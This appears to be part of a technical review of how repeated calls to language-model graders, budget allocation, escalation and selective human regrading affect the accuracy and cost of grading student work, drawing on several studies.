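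Repeated checks cause errors here too. An anytime-valid rule with a 5% error limit needs at least 14 unanimous calls to clear an item, because a grader that dissents 20% of the time returns 13 identical grades in 5.5% of runs. The program also needs a cap on calls, since an item with a dissent rate very close to 20% could take hundreds. The cautious choice is to flag any item still unresolved at the cap.

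A school could lower these numbers by starting from the dissent rates it has seen on similar items, most of which are probably near zero. It could also adapt the variance rule of Ciosek and colleagues, which stops sampling when the entropy estimate is precise enough.

### What the tests say about graders

None of these papers tested its rule on a grader. The closest case is ER-REASON, where a model may have to choose an emergency-room acuity score (how urgent a case is) from a short scale, much as a grader chooses a mark. CITE needed 12 samples there, which suggests that certifying a grade may take few samples when the model's answers are concentrated. Ota and colleagues certified only the model's most common answer, which may not be the right one.

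Many of the tests replay stored samples. This is a fair way to find out when a rule would stop, because samples for the same question are independent and their order carries no information. The main limit is the number of stored samples. With 16 per question, the replay of BARS could not show what a larger budget would have settled. Huang and colleagues drew repeatedly from 256 stored lines of reasoning per question and treated them as the model's true distribution.

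A school that planned to make only five calls per item would lose most of the savings on reasoning questions. In the data of Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, the first four verdicts would agree on about 91% of items, so the Beta rule would make about 4.1 calls per item, a saving of 18%. It would also accept every unanimous error after four calls.

Testing the rules on graders would be cheap, because several studies have already recorded repeated grades. *The Coin Flip Judge?* has 50 verdicts for each task and grader, enough to run each rule on some of them and compare its result with the others. Checking whether early stopping also preserves accuracy would require human grades for the same items.

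## Proofs and simulations on dividing a fixed budget among items

The stopping rules above decide when to stop grading one item, without fixing the total number of calls. Often the total is fixed, and the user has to divide it among the items. Saha and colleagues studied this problem for a grader that scores AI responses. They define an item's error as the difference between its average grade and the average the grader would give over unlimited calls, and they try to minimize the largest error across all items.

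### Calls in proportion to variance

If a grader's scores for an item have variance σ² and the item gets n calls, the mean score has a standard error of σ/√n. Suppose the user already knows every item's variance. The ROBIN algorithm then gives each new call to the item with the largest σ²/n, which is the item whose mean is least certain at that moment. This keeps the standard errors nearly equal. After B calls, apart from rounding, each item has received

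n = B × (its variance) / (sum of all the variances).

The table shows the result for three items and 50 calls.

| Variance | Calls under ROBIN | Standard error | Calls with equal shares | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40 | 0.16 | 16.7 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.16 | 16.7 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.16 | 16.7 | 0.05 |

With equal shares, the noisiest item would need 40 calls to reach a standard error of 0.16, so all three items would get 40, for a total of 120. In general, equal shares multiply the number of calls needed by the ratio of the largest variance to the average variance, which is 2.4 here.

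The problem of dividing a fixed budget among items is older than language models. In *Upper-Confidence-Bound Algorithms for Active Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Carpentier, Lazaric and colleagues (2015) estimated many means equally well by sampling each source in proportion to an upper bound on its variance.

### How the error bound follows

ROBIN provably gives every item its proportional share of calls, up to rounding. If one item ended up below its share, another must have gone above its own, because the total number of calls is fixed. But when the second item received its extra call, its σ²/n was lower than the first item's, so ROBIN would have given that call to the first item instead.

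The proof then assumes that the scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with the same variance. The chance that an item's mean is off by at least ε is then at most 2 exp(−nε²/2σ²). Substituting the item's share for n cancels its own variance and leaves

2 exp(−Bε²/2S), where S is the sum of all the variances.

This is the same for every item. With K items and a total allowed risk of δ, each item can have a risk of δ/K. Solving for ε gives the bound on the worst error:

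ε = √[(2S/B) × ln(2K/δ)].

The theorem as stated in the paper omits the 2 in front of S, although the proof derives it. In the three-item example, the bound for a risk of 5% is 0.49 with the 2 and 0.35 without it. If the scores are normally distributed, the worst error exceeds 0.49 about 0.6% of the time and 0.35 about 8% of the time, so the stated bound is too low for a 5% risk.

### Estimating the variances along the way

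In practice nobody knows the variances in advance. ROBIN-HOOD starts with a trial round that gives every item the same number of calls, then continues like ROBIN with an upper bound in place of each true variance. The upper bound is

estimated variance / (1 − √[4 ln(4KB/δ)/n]).

The upper bound on an item's variance is high when n is small and approaches the estimated variance as n grows. This partly protects items whose scores looked consistent by luck from getting too little of the budget. For normally distributed scores and a long enough trial round, Saha and colleagues prove that the upper bound is between one and three times the true variance. Each item then gets at least a third of its ideal share, so the guaranteed error grows by a factor of at most about √3.

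The proof needs a trial round of 16 ln(4KB/δ) calls per item. With 1,000 items, a budget of 50,000 calls and the δ of 0.007 that Saha and colleagues used in their experiments, that is about 385 calls per item, or 385,000 in total. The experiments used about 20 per item, so the theorem doesn't cover them. (With these values, the formula for the upper bound does not even give a positive number until an item has had 97 calls.)

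Grades on a short scale cause another problem. If all of an item's trial grades agree, its estimated variance is zero. The upper bound is that estimate multiplied by a factor, so it is also zero, and the item never gets another call. The proof assumes normally distributed scores, which are never exactly equal, so this case does not arise there.

### The HelpSteer2 simulations

Saha and colleagues tested both algorithms on 1,000 AI responses from HelpSteer2, a public dataset with human ratings. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, graded each response 30 times on each of four qualities, on a scale from 0 to 4. Whenever an algorithm sampled a grade, the simulation drew one of the 30 at random. The table gives the worst error among the 1,000 items, averaged over 50 runs.

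| Grader and quality | Equal shares, 50,000 calls | ROBIN-HOOD, 50,000 calls | ROBIN, 50,000 calls | Equal shares, 100,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, complexity | 0.385 | 0.324 | 0.314 | 0.266 |
| Llama, correctness | 0.420 | 0.296 | 0.288 | 0.310 |
| Llama, helpfulness | 0.383 | 0.314 | 0.321 | 0.265 |
| Llama, verbosity | 0.523 | 0.360 | 0.343 | 0.369 |
| GPT, complexity | 0.437 | 0.368 | 0.381 | 0.320 |
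| GPT, correctness | 0.451 | 0.300 | 0.273 | 0.321 |
| GPT, helpfulness | 0.413 | 0.265 | 0.263 | 0.291 |
| GPT, verbosity | 0.455 | 0.342 | 0.331 | 0.322 |

ROBIN-HOOD had a lower error than equal shares in every row of the table. Saha and colleagues conclude that it needs about half as many calls to reach the same error, but with 50,000 calls it matched equal shares at 100,000 in only four of the eight rows. Because the error falls in proportion to 1/√B, where B is the number of calls, the table implies a saving of 29% to 59% of the calls, averaging 44%.

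ROBIN-HOOD's advantage over equal shares shrinks as the budget grows. Its error was 26% lower on average at 50,000 calls and 17% lower at 100,000, while ROBIN's advantage did not shrink. A likely reason is that some items looked more consistent than they were in the trial round and then received too few calls, so their errors stopped falling. A shorter trial round of about 11 calls per item made this worse: ROBIN-HOOD's error levelled off and was no lower than that of equal shares by 50,000 calls. Saha and colleagues chose the longer trial round because it did well in these same experiments, so a new user might choose a less suitable length.

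### Where the gain disappears

If all items have the same variance, the largest variance equals the average and ROBIN gives each item an equal share of the budget. The method helps only if a few items are much noisier than the rest. Repeat-run studies suggest this is common. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, for example, the median flip rate was about 5% and the highest was 56%.

The trial round is a bigger problem when the budget is small. In the three-item example, ten trial calls per item use 30 of the 50 calls. The other 20 should all go to the noisiest item, which brings it to 30 calls and a standard error of 0.18, compared with 0.16 under ROBIN and 0.24 with equal shares. A budget of 30 calls would leave nothing to reallocate. The simulations used 50 or 100 calls per item, while the studies of student work in earlier sections used five.

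A shorter trial round leaves more calls to reallocate but gives worse estimates of the variances. For normally distributed scores, the typical error of an estimated variance is 71% of the true value after five calls and 32% after twenty. On a pass-or-fail item where the grader gives the less common verdict 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance that five trial calls all agree and the estimated variance is zero.

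ROBIN is also designed to estimate mean scores accurately, which is a different goal from measuring each item's uncertainty. It gives the fewest calls to items whose grades seem consistent. In the example, the item with the least variable grades gets only two calls, while the flagging rule in the section on stopping rules requires 13 to clear an item. Unequal numbers of calls also make plug-in entropies hard to compare.

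### Several graders with different prices

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, extend the problem to a choice among graders with known prices and unknown variances. They prove that each item should go to the grader with the lowest product of price and variance. This is because a fixed sum buys fewer calls from a more expensive grader, so the squared standard error is price × variance / money spent.

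For example, suppose GPT-6.2 Astra costs 3.2 cents per call and has a variance of 0.1 on some item, while GPT-6.2 Sol costs 0.8 cents and has a variance of 0.3. Multiplying cost by variance gives 0.32 for Astra and 0.24 for Sol, so Sol is the better choice. A dollar spent on Sol gives a standard error of 0.049, against 0.057 for Astra. If Sol's variance on another item were 0.5 and Astra's were still 0.1, Sol's product would be 0.40 and Astra would be the better choice.

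How the money should be divided among items depends on which error the user wants to reduce. With one grader and 50 calls, the three-item example gives these shares:

| Quantity to minimise | Share follows | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error | Variance | 40, 8, 2 |
| Sum of squared errors | Standard deviation | 30, 13, 7 |
| Sum of absolute errors | Cube root of the variance | 26, 15, 9 |

When the variances are unknown, Lee and colleagues' algorithm also begins with a trial round, but it adds a fixed margin to each estimated standard deviation, so an item with identical trial grades still gets more calls. On a 0–4 scale with 1,000 items, three graders and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.6 points after 20 trial calls. That is more than twice the largest standard deviation possible on the scale, so the resulting shares of the budget would be close to equal. The proof shows that the algorithm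 approaches the ideal division as the budget grows, and the tests on synthetic data used budgets large enough for thousands of calls per item.

Lee and colleagues also used the recorded HelpSteer2 grades, with three graders at equal prices. Their algorithm had a lower error than dividing the calls equally among all pairs of item and grader. A variant designed for normally distributed scores, which needs no margin, did at least as well, although it has no guarantee for grades on a fixed scale. Because the prices were equal, this experiment did not test how well the method trades price against variance. On synthetic data, the hardest case was when noisy graders were cheap, because the products of price and variance were then similar and the best grader was hard to identify.

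The method assumes that all graders would give the same average score over unlimited calls. This assumption can be badly wrong: the four models that graded the asteroid-mining plans gave averages from 10.75 to 19.75 out of 26. A cheap grader that always returns the same wrong score has zero variance, so the rule would always choose it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the true score cannot be recovered from biased graders without further information. They kept only the HelpSteer2 items on which all three graders had the same most common score, so their test largely avoided this problem.

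### Asking a stronger grader only when needed

Another way to use two graders is *escalation*, in which a cheap grader marks every item and sends only those whose verdicts are uncertain to a strong grader. The strong grader's verdict replaces the cheap grader's. Unlike the methods above, escalation can correct wrong verdicts as well as noisy ones.

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used as its cheap grader a reward model, which scores AI answers directly without writing text. The reward model compared two answers and, in the same pass, measured how far the pair was from its training data. The pairs furthest from that data went to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the accuracy when about a quarter of the pairs went to DeepSeek-R1. RM-Bench tests whether a grader can ignore differences in style.

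| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Most uncertain quarter escalated | Random quarter escalated | DeepSeek-R1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.3% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 68.0% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 88.1% |

Counting calls slightly overstates the advantage of choosing pairs by uncertainty, because DeepSeek-R1 takes longer on uncertain pairs. On RewardBench, escalating the most uncertain 24% took 540 seconds, about as long as escalating a random 42%. In that time, random escalation reached 89.1%, so choosing by uncertainty was still 1.5 points better.

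The price difference can be much larger. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, used Jev, a commercial model that returns only a probability for each allowed verdict. Jev cost $0.044 per 1,000 verdicts, while GPT-6 Astra cost $12.18. They sent a pair of AI answers to GPT-6 when Jev's highest probability was below a preset threshold. Of 1,610 new pairs, 31% went to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

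The saving depends on how well the cheap grader can do the task. On two new sets of questions with objectively correct answers, Jev alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. Combining the two matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but 74% of the pairs were escalated to GPT-6, so this saved only a quarter of the cost. The escalation threshold also needs local testing. Li, Miao and colleagues found that choosing the threshold that looked best on about 100 labelled items carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Requiring a margin of safety reduced the risk to about 5%.

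Escalation improves on the strong grader only when the cheap grader is right and the strong one is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found few such cases. They compared Jev with three fast language models on nine sets of human-graded material, including student chemistry answers and essays by language learners. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, versus an expected 50% if their errors were independent. Escalating from Jev to these models was at most 2.7 points more accurate than using the best single grader, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. With each company's more expensive model as the strong grader, the gain was at most 1.7 points.

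On student work, the more expensive grader may not be the better one. On the chemistry answers, Jev agreed with the teaching assistants on 81.0% of rubric criteria, and the three language models agreed on 76.1% to 79.2%. Agreement was low on the essays, where Jev matched the rounded average of the human ratings 13.4% of the time and the language models matched it 14.1% to 29.8% of the time. A school should therefore check the strong grader against human grades before paying for escalation.

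A cheap grader could grade each answer several times and escalate it to a stronger grader if the grades differ, though neither Xu and colleagues nor Li, Miao and colleagues used repeated sampling this way. In the exam example from the section on costs, grading each answer five times with GPT-6 Luna costs $4. If 10.5% of answers got split grades, as in the study by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, grading each of those once with GPT-6.2 Astra would add about $7. The total of about $11 compares with $64 for grading every answer once with Astra. But answers that got the same wrong grade every time would never be escalated, and these made up at least 47% of all errors in that study.

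### One average over many items

Developers often need only the average score over a whole benchmark. The variance of an average over K items is

(1/K²) × the sum of σ²/n over all items.

The sum of σ²/n over all items is smallest when each item's number of calls, n, is proportional to its standard deviation, σ. This rule is called *Neyman allocation*, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. One more call on an item lowers its term in the sum by roughly σ²/n². The sum is smallest when this reduction is the same for every item, which makes n proportional to σ.

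In the three-item example, Neyman allocation lowers the variance of the average by 26% compared with equal shares. ROBIN's shares, which are designed to limit the worst error, give the same variance as equal shares, so they don't help a developer who wants a benchmark average. Under ROBIN every item has the same σ²/n, namely S/B, so the sum is K × S/B, as it is with equal shares.

In *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Neyman allocation on benchmark averages. The noise in their data comes from the tested model, not from a grader, because the model answers the same question correctly on some runs and wrongly on others. They recorded 1,024 answers to each question from six Qwen models and simulated smaller budgets on 107 combinations of model and benchmark. The table shows how much three versions of Neyman allocation reduced the variance of the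 average compared with equal shares.

| Average runs per question | Variances taken directly from the trial round | Variances pooled across questions | True variances known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.7% | 12.8% | 59.3% |
| 16 | 7.4% | 19.9% | 60.1% |
| 32 | 8.1% | 27.0% | 60.5% |
| 64 | 8.5% | 33.6% | 60.7% |

Most of the possible gain is lost because the variances have to be estimated. With an average of eight runs per question, the trial round used to estimate them takes four runs in the pooled version and six in the direct one. The direct version, which estimates each question's variance from its own trial answers, works poorly because a question whose answers are all right or all wrong gets an estimated variance of zero. The pooled version assumes that the success rates of all questions follow a common distribution and estimates its shape from the whole trial round. A unanimous question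 then keeps a small positive variance that depends on how the other questions turned out. Even the pooled version did up to 2.4% worse than equal shares on one combination.

A similar problem arises in experimental design. Cai and Rafi's *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (2022) shows that Neyman allocation based on a small trial round can be less precise than equal shares, especially if the groups have similar variances or the data contain extreme values. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) attributes this loss of precision to trial rounds that greatly underestimate a group's standard deviation. That group then gets too few observations, and its error can dominate the result.

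Reusing the trial grades in the final average can also bias it, because those grades helped determine how many more calls each item received. Shen and colleagues avoid this by averaging the two rounds separately and combining the averages with a weight fixed in advance. Lee and colleagues leave the trial grades out of the final scores. ROBIN-HOOD averages all the grades.

### The ceiling on what repetition can buy

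A benchmark average is also uncertain because the benchmark contains only some of the questions that it could have contained. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separate the two sources of error. For N questions with R runs each, the variance of the score is

(b + w/R) / N,

where b is the variance of the success rate between questions and w is the average variance between runs of the same question. More runs reduce only w/R. Even unlimited runs can therefore reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1 + w/b, which Zhou and colleagues call the *variance ceiling*.

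In tests of 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode problems, with five runs per problem, the largest factor by which repeated runs could reduce the variance had a median of 1.34 and a maximum of 1.71. The width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so unlimited runs could narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. For the median model, two runs per problem narrow it by 7% compared with one run, and five runs narrow it by 11%. Doubling the number of problems would narrow it by 29%.

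New problems cost money to write and check, so running each problem more than once can still be worthwhile. If a new problem costs as much as C runs, the best number of runs per problem is √(C × w/b). With Zhou and colleagues' w/b ratio of 0.28, the best number is about five if a new problem costs as much as 88 runs, and one if it costs less than about 3.5 runs.

The noise in this study again comes from the tested model, because LeetCode grades programs by running them against test cases and nearly always gives the same program the same verdict. The temperature was 0.3, and a higher one would probably raise the ceiling on how much repetition can help. The models also either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, which left little variation for repetition to average out.

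The same formula applies to a model grader if w is the variance between calls on the same response. The ceiling is then one divided by the intraclass correlation of a single score, so it can be calculated from earlier results. Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation of 0.748 on the mission plans gives a ceiling of 1.34, so repeated grading could narrow the interval by at most 14%. GPT-4o-mini's correlation of 0.575 in *The Coin Flip Judge?* gives a ceiling of 1.74, so the interval could narrow by at most 24%.

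The ceiling applies only to conclusions about items beyond those graded. A teacher who wants the average of one class on one exam isn't generalising to other items, so the variance of that average is w/(N × R), which more repetition can reduce towards zero. Repetition does not remove any error that the grader makes on every call.

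## Classroom data with human regrading

Repeated calls can save a school money if they reduce the time people spend grading. In *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026) tested this on real coursework. Their method, SURE (Selective Uncertainty-based Re-Evaluation), grades each answer 20 times and takes the most common grade. If the agreement rate among the 20 grades is below a threshold, a human grades the answer instead.

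### The SURE study

The answers came from 46 graduate students in an introductory programming course for psychologists. The five assignments had 130 questions, a mix of coding exercises and open questions, and each answer earned between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.25. Three small models graded the answers: GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5 nano and the open model gpt-oss-20b.

Four of the researchers also graded the answers, though one graded only the first and last assignments. A program recorded how long each person spent on each answer. The most common human grade counted as correct, and if grades tied for most common, any of them counted.

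The researchers used the first assignment to choose the threshold. The best value varied with the model and prompt, and the median over 56 combinations was 0.7. They then applied 0.7 to the other four assignments. They simulated the human regrading by replacing the model's grade on each answer SURE flagged with one that a randomly chosen human grader had already given.

The table shows the results on those four assignments. Bias is the average error on the 0–1 scale, and a negative value means grades were too low. The overall saving combines the three people who graded all four assignments.

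| Grader | Chance of a correct grade | Bias | Time saved, by assignment and person | Time saved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 91–95% | −0.039 to +0.016 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 nano with regrading | 78% | −0.045 | 42–59% | 49% |
| GPT-5 nano with regrading | 87% | −0.037 | 40–80% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-20b with regrading | 89% | −0.027 | 78–87% | 82% |
| All three models with regrading | 93% | −0.007 | 26–58% | 46% |

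With regrading, the three-model ensemble was about as accurate as a typical human grader and less biased than most, and none of the single models did as well.

Small errors on single answers can add up to a large error in a student's grade. On the Dutch ten-point scale, the ensemble's majority vote without regrading put one student 3.2 points below the lowest human grade. With regrading, the largest deviation was 0.4 points. Regrading also raised the share of assignment grades within the range of human grades from 26–56% to 85–91%.

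### Why single models miss more errors

GPT-5 nano and gpt-oss-20b saved more time than the ensemble because they flagged fewer answers, but many of their unflagged grades were wrong, often with all or nearly all of the repeated samples in agreement. GPT-4.1 nano did worst, since it saved hardly more time than the ensemble and its final grades were wrong about three times as often.

A threshold of 0.7 is also much stricter for an ensemble than for a single model. A single model can return a different grade on 6 of its 20 calls without triggering a flag. In the ensemble, each model supplies a third of the grades, so if two models always return 0.75 and the third always returns 0.5, the agreement rate is about 0.67. The answer then goes to a human, even though each model alone would have an agreement rate of 1.

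The ensemble's agreement rates formed two clusters, and the 0.7 threshold fell between them. If one of the three models consistently disagreed with the other two, agreement rates would cluster near 0.67, which may be why this threshold worked so well for the ensemble.

Mixing models improved the flagging more than the vote. On the last assignment, 76% of students fell within the human range under gpt-oss-20b's majority grades, but only 48% did under the ensemble's. The ensemble also cost more because it needed 60 calls per answer, 20 to each of three models.

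### Choosing a flagging threshold

Korthals and colleagues chose each threshold on the first assignment to maximise the *F1 score*:

F1 = 2 × errors caught / (2 × errors caught + false alarms + errors missed).

F1 treats a false alarm as just as bad as a missed error, which seldom matches a school's priorities. Suppose a set of answers contains 60 wrong grades. One threshold flags 100 answers and catches 40 of the errors, for an F1 of 0.50. A second flags 30 answers and catches 24, for an F1 of 0.53. The second threshold scores higher, although it misses 16 more errors. At 12 seconds per answer, about the average speed of one grader in the study, reviewing the 70 extra answers flagged by the first threshold would take 14 minutes.

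The first assignment also led to an overestimate of the time saved. With thresholds tuned on that assignment, the ensemble saved 83% to 88% of the grading time. The ensemble flagged far more answers on the later assignments because the questions were harder and the threshold of 0.7 was higher than those that had suited it on the first. For single models, 0.7 was too low.

Korthals and colleagues suggest simpler rules for teachers who have no graded answers to tune on. These teachers could flag every answer with even one dissenting grade, or regrade a fixed share of answers, starting with the least certain. Regrading a fixed share makes the workload predictable but doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy.

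The researchers also tried two other uncertainty measures, one of which accounts for how far the grades are from the most common grade. Both helped predict errors, but neither did better than the agreement rate. On a scale with only five grades, the measures were highly correlated.

### What made the samples more useful

Repeated grades are informative only if they can differ, so Korthals and colleagues tried several ways to make them vary. They graded the first assignment under 48 combinations of model, settings and prompt, which took about 2.1 million calls.

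Raising the temperature helped GPT-4.1 nano only in combination with a high *top-p*, a setting that limits each draw to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. At a top-p of 0.1, often only one token remains, so temperature makes little difference. According to the study's regression, setting both to 1 raised the chance of a correct majority grade from about 83% to 86%, while the chance that a single grade was correct stayed at about 80%.

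Three changes to the prompt did not help:

- Shuffling the order of the rubric criteria had no clear effect.
- Asking the model to grade as a strict, lenient, meticulous or sloppy person had no clear effect either.
- Spreading the calls over six languages made grades worse. For GPT-4.1 nano, the chance that a single grade was correct fell from about 80% to 68%, while the majority grade lost only about one point. The two reasoning models suffered less.

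The regression measured accuracy, including accuracy after regrading. It did not directly test whether a prompt made disagreement a better sign of error. A change that only caused more flags would also have raised accuracy after regrading, because more grades would have come from humans.

Better rubric wording can fix errors that repeated sampling would not reveal. In an earlier trial, students were to lose a point under one rubric if they didn't "explicitly" mention division by zero, and GPT-4o often penalised students who wrote that you cannot divide by 0. In that trial, 45% of the grades on this question were wrong. With a reworded rubric, the error rate across all automated conditions in the new study was 14%. The models also differed between the studies, so the wording may not explain the whole improvement.

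### Seven samples from larger models

Korthals and colleagues later regraded the four test assignments with GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Codestral 25.01, a model built for writing code. Each model graded every answer seven times, so the ensemble had 21 grades per answer. The runs took two to seven hours per model, and GPT-5 was the slowest.

With seven grades, the agreement rate moves in steps of 14 percentage points. Five matching grades give 0.71 and four give 0.57, so a threshold of 0.7 flags an answer only if at least three grades differ from the majority. Any threshold between 0.58 and 0.71 flags the same answers.

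The next table shows how many of the 46 students got an overall course grade within the range of the human grades.

| Grader | One call | Majority vote | With regrading | Grading time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34 | 36 | 40 | 93–96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 8 | 18 | 83–85% |
| Codestral 25.01 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 50–55% |
| All three models | – | 11 | 44 | 39–42% |

Flagging improved GPT-5's accuracy on single answers only slightly, because its grades hardly varied across repeated calls, whether or not they matched the human grades. Even a single call never put a course grade more than half a point outside the human range. Korthals and colleagues suggest that models this strong may not need human review.

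The two weaker models made the majority vote less accurate, but their disagreement revealed some of GPT-5's errors. For the first human grader, regrading with the ensemble brought four more students into range than regrading with GPT-5 alone, but it would take 432 minutes instead of 52.

### Checking a grade against the student's other answers

Kortemeyer and Nöhl (2024), in *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics*, also graded repeatedly but looked for errors differently. They used handwritten thermodynamics exams from 252 students at ETH Zurich. GPT-4o transcribed the pages, and GPT-4-Turbo graded each part of each problem ten times.

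Their check relies on *item response theory*, a standard method in test design. It estimates an ability θ for each student, and a difficulty b and a discrimination a (how sharply the item separates strong students from weak ones) for each rubric item. The expected credit is then

1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

If a is 1 and the student's ability is 2 units above the item's difficulty, the expected credit is 0.88. If the model gives this student 0.2, the difference of 0.68 counts as the uncertainty, and with a threshold of 0.5 the item goes to a human. The estimates all come from the model's own grades, so the check needs no human grades.

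The strictness of the check determines how much work is left for humans. Kortemeyer and Nöhl measured quality only on the accepted items, using R², the share of the variation in the teaching assistants' point totals that a straight-line fit to the model's totals explains.

| Rule | Items graded automatically | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty below 0.5 | 80% | 0.72 |
| The same, and only items the model marked as correct | 50% | 0.91 |
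| Stricter thresholds | 21% | 0.96 |
| Strictest useful setting | 3% | 0.98 |

Accepting only items marked as correct also protects students. Without that rule, the check would tend to accept a wrong zero for a weak student, because the formula predicts a zero, and would send that student's unexpectedly good answers to review.

This check uses one score per item and ignores the spread of the ten grades. Kortemeyer and Nöhl did use the spread, along with other statistics, to look for unclear rubric items. Rewriting the items they found slightly worsened the overall match with human grades, and the statistics missed two items that contained copying errors. Kortemeyer and Nöhl suspect that ten runs were excessive, since three were enough to settle some clearly right or wrong answers.

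In a later study from the same group, *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica, 2025), GPT-5 graded each answer in 342 exams only once. R² was 0.85 without a filter, 0.89 when the filter accepted 81% of the items, and 0.95 when it accepted about 30%. The exams and models differ too much for a direct comparison with the thermodynamics results, but the study shows that filtering can work without repeated calls.

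The check can also catch errors that repetition would probably miss. One strong student in the calculus exam made a sign error and then continued correctly. The teaching assistant gave credit for the later step, but GPT-5, which was generally unable to award such follow-up points, gave none. The check flagged the score because it was surprisingly low for this student. The method needs a large exam and fails if there are more rubric items than students.

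### Calibrated confidence in place of samples

Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiL(L)Grader*, also identify doubtful answers without repeated sampling and send them to a human. They fine-tuned a small open model on several thousand graded answers, took its confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the possible grades, and calibrated that confidence on other human-graded answers. The system accepts grades whose confidence is above a threshold and trains further on the human corrections to the rest.

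They measured agreement with human grades using *quadratic weighted kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It penalises a two-point error four times as much as a one-point error. They treated 0.80 as expert level. The table shows results after at least one round of corrections.

| Answers | Graded automatically | Agreement on these | Agreement on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
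| Data mining | 35% | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| School science, three rounds | 36–48% | 0.41–0.76 | 0.25–0.50 |
| Engineering, threshold 0.5 | 90% | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Engineering, threshold 0.8 | 45% | 0.84 | 0.42 |

According to the paper's summary, the system grades 35% to 65% of answers at expert level on all three datasets. In the detailed results, it reaches that level only twice, for 35% and 45% of answers, and never on school science. The 35% for data mining is only 46 answers. Still, the accepted grades were more reliable than the rejected ones in every case, which is what a school needs from a flagging method.

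CHiL(L)Grader saves model calls but requires training data. It suits a course with thousands of old graded answers and staff who can run their own model, while SURE works on a new course with any commercial model.

### When the calls pay for themselves

For each answer, repeated grading with selective review costs less than grading everything by hand if

calls × price per call < share of time saved × grading time × hourly wage.

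The first grader in the SURE study spent 748 minutes on the four test assignments, or about 12 seconds on each of the roughly 3,800 answers. Grading everything by hand would cost $374 at the $30 an hour assumed in the section on costs. The last column shows the highest price per call at which each method would break even.

| Method | Calls | Minutes saved | Value of the time | Break-even price per call |
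|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ensemble, 60 calls per answer | 228,000 | 345 | $172 | 0.08 cents |
| Second ensemble, 21 calls per answer | 80,000 | 316 | $158 | 0.20 cents |
| GPT-5, 7 calls per answer | 27,000 | 696 | $348 | 1.3 cents |

With the 1,500 input and 500 output tokens assumed earlier, a call costs 0.04 cents on GPT-6 Luna and 0.4 cents on GPT-6.1 Terra. At Luna's price, the first ensemble's calls would cost $91 and leave a net saving of about $80. At Terra's price they would cost over $900. (These are prices for current models, and a new ensemble might flag a different share of answers.)

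GPT-5's high break-even price doesn't mean that all seven calls are worthwhile, because most of the saving would come from the first call. At GPT-6.2 Sol's price of 0.8 cents, the six extra calls per answer would cost about $182, and regrading the flagged answers would cost another $26. In the study, the extra calls and regrading raised the number of students within the human range from 34 to 40. The same $208 would pay a human grader to regrade about 56% of all the answers, chosen at random. Korthals and colleagues did not test this, but it might well have done better.

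Repeated calls make more sense for work that takes longer to grade. An essay that takes ten minutes to grade by hand costs $5. If the second ensemble's 42% saving carried over, it would save $2.10 per essay, while 21 calls at GPT-6.2 Astra's 3.2 cents each would cost $0.67. Each call would cost somewhat more for a long essay.

Model grading did not break even on the thermodynamics exams. Transcribing and grading one exam cost about $7. Kortemeyer and Nöhl estimate that a teaching assistant would take 20 minutes, which costs $6.67 at $20 an hour. If humans still grade half the items, the model saves only about $3.33 of that. ETH has two assistants grade each problem, but even replacing both on the other half would save about $6.67, slightly less than the model cost. Prices have changed a great deal since 2024, so the result could be different now.

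### What simulated regrading leaves out

The people in the SURE study graded answers without seeing a model's grade. But a teacher who reviews a flagged answer will often see the model's grade and rationale first, and may accept a plausible mistake.

The time savings are also estimates. Each person graded all the answers to one question in a row, which is faster than jumping between questions. Someone who grades only the flagged answers may take longer on each, because they have to recall each question's rubric for just a few answers. The recorded times also leave out the work of running the models.

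The accuracy after regrading is probably too high as well, because the same people supplied both the replacement grades and the correct grades. Three people graded most of the test assignments. If all three disagreed, each of their grades counted as correct, so a human grade was wrong only when the other two people agreed on a different one. A teacher from outside the study would match the correct grades less often. Korthals and colleagues also point out that drawing a grader at random averages out strict and lenient habits, whereas a real course may have only one grader.

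CHiL(L)Grader's tests have a similar limitation, since existing grades stood in for teachers' corrections.

Some evidence comes from live courses, but it does not settle these questions. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* describes teaching assistants who read essays with suggestions from an AI system. They agreed with 88% of its rubric judgments and corrected 12%. The agreement rate alone doesn't show how many of the accepted judgments were right, or whether the assistants would have reached them on their own.

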